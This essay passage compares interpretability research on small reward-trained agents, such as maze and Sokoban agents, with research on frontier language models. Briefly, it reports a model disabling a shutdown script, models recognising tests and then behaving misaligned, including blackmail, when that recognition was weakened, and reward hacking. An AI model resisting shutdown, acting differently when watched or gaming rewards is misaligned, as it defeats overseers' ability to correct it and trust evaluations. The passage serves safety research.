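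Difficulty alone doesn't explain which problems people solved. The most complete answer is to a problem graded C, while the two problems on tiny gridworld networks, which have the easier grade of B, have no matching published work. Perhaps nobody tried them, or people tried, failed and didn't publish. They may also be dull, since Nanda warned that an agent on a very simple task might only memorise a series of steps.

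Researchers have learned a good deal about how agents plan, but much less about how they represent goals, which was his main concern. The maze study is the only substantial answer to the problems on misgeneralised goals, and it doesn't explain how the network settles a conflict between two goals. Plans may be easier to study because the agent soon carries them out, so researchers can label every square by what the agent does there. When two goals lead to the same actions, researchers can't use those actions to label which goal the agent has.

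### What small agents make possible

Agents with simple rewards are still useful for studying goals, because researchers know exactly what the training rewards. In CoinRun it was getting the coin, so anything else the agent pursues departs from the reward. The reward for a frontier model can be much harder to describe. When the Google DeepMind team read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's frontier models, it found signs that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested. The team says an obvious next step would be to ask whether training had rewarded such behaviour, and if so why.

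Human feedback adds a further complication because the reward comes from another neural network, the reward model. Elliott and colleagues point out that this model is trained on little preference data compared with the text used in pretraining, which in their theory may favour simple solutions over more accurate ones. They think this fits the way reward models tend to rely on features such as an answer's length or its use of lists. Anyone who finds an unexpected goal in a language model trained this way has to work out whether the language model learned the wrong goal from the reward or the reward model failed to capture people's preferences.

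Small agents also take little compute to retrain, so researchers can run proper experiments on what causes an agent to learn what it does. Elliott and colleagues tested whether training data could determine which direction the mouse's network treats as special. They trained new agents with extra episodes in which the mouse started directly to the right of the cheese. With ordinary data, "right" was the only special direction in about 15% of agents. This rose to 60 out of 100 agents when 20% of the episodes came from the extra set, and to 77 out of 100 when 30% did.

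An experiment with one run of each kind could easily have missed such an effect. In the same team's test of whether certain starting positions matter, 91.4% of normal agents reached the final phase of training, compared with 67.0% of agents trained without those positions. If the team had trained just one of each, the chance that only the normal agent reached that phase would have been 0.914 × 0.33, or 30%. Most of the time the two would have had the same result, and in about 6% of cases only the other agent would have reached it. Repeating the training of a frontier model a hundred times would cost far too much, so experiments of this kind need small networks.

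A third advantage is that researchers can hope to explain most of a small agent, and a well-understood network is useful for testing methods. Barez and colleagues say the field lacks accepted benchmarks and suggest using toy models with known mechanisms. The Sokoban agent could serve this purpose. If a new method for finding features missed the agent's path channels, researchers would have reason to distrust the method on other networks. Taufeeque and colleagues have already made this kind of comparison with sparse autoencoders.

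Any such benchmark should remain open to correction, because even careful explanations of small networks change. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 study explained the algorithm these networks learned, a 2024 study argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 study found both explanations incomplete.

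Testing interpretability methods on an agent requires only that a method which fails on a known network is likely to fail on an unknown one. This is a fairly modest premise, though a method designed for transformers may fail on a convolutional network for reasons that don't matter elsewhere. Using agents to learn how reward shapes goals in general requires that the results hold for much larger networks with a different training history, and there is little evidence that they do.

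### The case for staying close to frontier models

The Google DeepMind team would instead start with what it calls robustly useful settings, which resemble important aspects of future AI and are likely to produce interesting findings. Its examples include reasoning models, worrying behaviour in deployed models and what models learn during fine-tuning. It leaves out toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 small, and models deliberately trained to misbehave, arguing that their quirks may not generalise. The team still thinks good projects on such models are possible, but expects a more convincing reason for each.

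This objection applies to research on any system far from the frontier, whether or not the system learned from reward. It would count against much of the early research on language models as well as research on agents that solve mazes or play Sokoban.

The team's view is called pragmatic interpretability. A researcher first picks a goal that would help with future AI, then finds a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model, to track progress towards that goal. The researcher tries the simplest methods first and uses complicated ones only if those fail.

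The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. The researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to weaken this recognition. The misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. They did this without a detailed understanding of how the model recognises a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector.

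The intervention may have done more than weaken the model's awareness of the test, as with the later Claude models. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges this difficulty in general terms. The result also depends on the choice of vector, since several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. Even so, the researchers found a problem in a model that was about to be released, which no study of a game-playing agent has done.

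The team also draws on its disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of its effort in 2024. It had measured progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reproduced activations, but says it learned far more from practical tests. For example, its prediction that probes built on a few sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. Similarly, a more detailed diagram of an agent's network is not necessarily progress unless someone can use it to predict or change something.

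By that standard, the best agent research does well. The Google DeepMind team accepts a correct, non-trivial prediction as a proxy task if understanding the phenomenon serves a larger goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues repaired their agent for larger boards, they made a precise prediction and tested it clearly. But their work lacks the larger goal, because few people need a better Sokoban player.

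The preference for simple methods favours language models in another way. The team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. A maze agent writes nothing down and takes no instructions, so researchers can't use either of these simple methods and have to begin with more laborious ones.

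One premise of the pragmatic case is that work should pay off within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five years in case very capable AI arrives soon. The team adds that frequent feedback would speed up research even on a longer schedule, so a reader who expects slow progress in AI could still accept much of the argument.

The team also judges, without testing it, that findings from small networks transfer poorly. This premise matters more for agents. The maze and Sokoban studies offer some support for it, since their findings have been hard to reuse elsewhere. Steering did carry over from the maze to language models, but researchers were developing it on both at around the same time, so language models may not have needed the maze work.

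CoinRun illustrates why a method may not transfer between language models and agents even when their problems look alike. One project that the Google DeepMind team supervised tried to stop a language model from learning a misleading cue that was present in every training example, without changing the data. The solution was to remove activations along directions for the unwanted concept during fine-tuning. CoinRun has a similar cue, because the end wall accompanies every reward. But a pretrained language model can have separate directions for the cue and the intended concept before fine-tuning starts. An agent starts with random weights and always sees the coin and the wall together, so little in its training would lead it to form separate directions for them. The solution for language models therefore probably wouldn't work in CoinRun, and a solution designed for CoinRun might be unnecessary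 in a language model.

### Ambitious and developmental replies

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. Ambitious interpretability, as Barez and colleagues call it, aims to understand a network's computations completely, in the hope of ruling out hidden failures. Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that future AI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

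Gao's evidence of progress comes from small language models. A 2022 study explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao and his colleagues train new models in which most connections are zero, and they can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team built its models to be interpretable while the earlier team explained an existing one. He also reports that every interpretability method still scores zero on the strictest available tests.

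Gao thinks small models can prepare researchers to understand larger ones, so that understanding a model as large as GPT-1 would teach them how to understand GPT-2. This gives some support to work on small agents, but only if they share recurring parts with the large models people care about. The case for studying small language models is stronger, since they have the same architecture as large ones and do the same task. The Sokoban agent's path channels recur in other networks that play Sokoban, but there is no evidence of them in a language model.

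A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Removing a component may also reveal little, because other parts sometimes compensate. These objections apply less to an agent with 96 channels, though fully understanding such a small agent is also less obviously useful.

People also disagree about how to choose research in general. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that nobody can predict their uses. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what mechanics or evolution would be good for, let alone within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Both claims may be true, and neither is a particular reason to be curious about agents.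 But the argument from curiosity does count against having nearly everyone in a field study the same few kinds of model.

Developmental interpretability offers a stronger reason to study agents. Barez and colleagues describe it as an attempt to explain training itself by looking for stages and sudden transitions. Its premise is that some properties of a network are easier to understand from how they formed than from the finished weights. A closely related approach, which they call interpretability across time, aims to predict bad behaviour before training ends and prevent it by changing the training. Both need many checkpoints, which are hard to get for large models and easy to save for a small agent.

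The gridworld studies give this premise some support, since susceptibilities helped to identify starting positions that affected later training before their importance was visible in the agent's behaviour. Controlling training is proving harder than observing it. Elliott and colleagues also tried to calculate which change to the mix of starting positions would reshape the final phase in a chosen way. They trained agents on the altered mix, but the results weren't clear enough to pursue.

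Researchers first applied susceptibilities to language models and have since scaled them to models with more than a billion parameters. They applied them to agents later, and so far only to agents with about 200,000 parameters. This is evidence that the two kinds of network can share methods, but it doesn't show that useful methods come from work on agents.

### Studying the training runs of language models

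A middle position accepts Nanda's original reason for interest in reinforcement learning but applies it to language models. If the goal is to learn how reward shapes the models people will use, researchers could study language models during reinforcement learning. They would keep the transformer, the readable output and their existing software, and would not need to assume that an agent that moves a mouse around a grid resembles a coding assistant.

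The Google DeepMind team is already moving in this direction. It supervised Venhoff and colleagues' work on what reasoning training adds to a base model. It also considers the transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training useful to study, because anything the model learned during that training should show up in them. The transcripts contained some odd behaviour, including apparent frustration, with the model writing "My trust in reality is fading". The team notes that its work on them was much less productive before it had a specific question to answer.

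This position depends on the premise that reinforcement learning adds something important to these models that pretraining did not. Anthropic's reward-hacking study supports that premise, because the misbehaviour spread well beyond what the training had rewarded. The mathematics experiments by Du and colleagues support it less, because most of their small model's early gain came from formatting answers correctly. If reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable, ordinary interpretability work on pretrained models would cover much of what needs explaining.

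Lack of access is the main obstacle. To explain how a behaviour developed, researchers need checkpoints from before, during and after training, as well as the environments and rewards. Companies that sell closed models keep most of this private. The Google DeepMind team attributes part of the success of Anthropic's researchers to being among the first to examine new frontier models and to having proprietary data, such as transcripts from reinforcement learning, and expects that most of its readers lack these advantages. Barez and colleagues also say that training checkpoints remain hard to obtain.

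Researchers outside the frontier laboratories can train open models and save the checkpoints, as Du and colleagues did. Such runs are short and cover a narrow range of tasks, so they may miss whatever appears only after long training on varied environments. The resulting models are still much closer to a frontier model than a gridworld agent is. For these researchers, they are probably the better choice for most questions about what reinforcement learning does to a language model.

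Reward-trained agents remain the better choice when a question needs a hundred training runs or an exactly known reward. A researcher could then check the answer on an open language model, which would also begin to test whether findings transfer. For example, the mouse's network kept getting simpler after its behaviour had settled, and a researcher could look for the same pattern in a language model whose score has levelled off during reinforcement learning. Estimating regret would again take the most compute, and Elliott and colleagues suggest a less demanding substitute, such as a learned value function.
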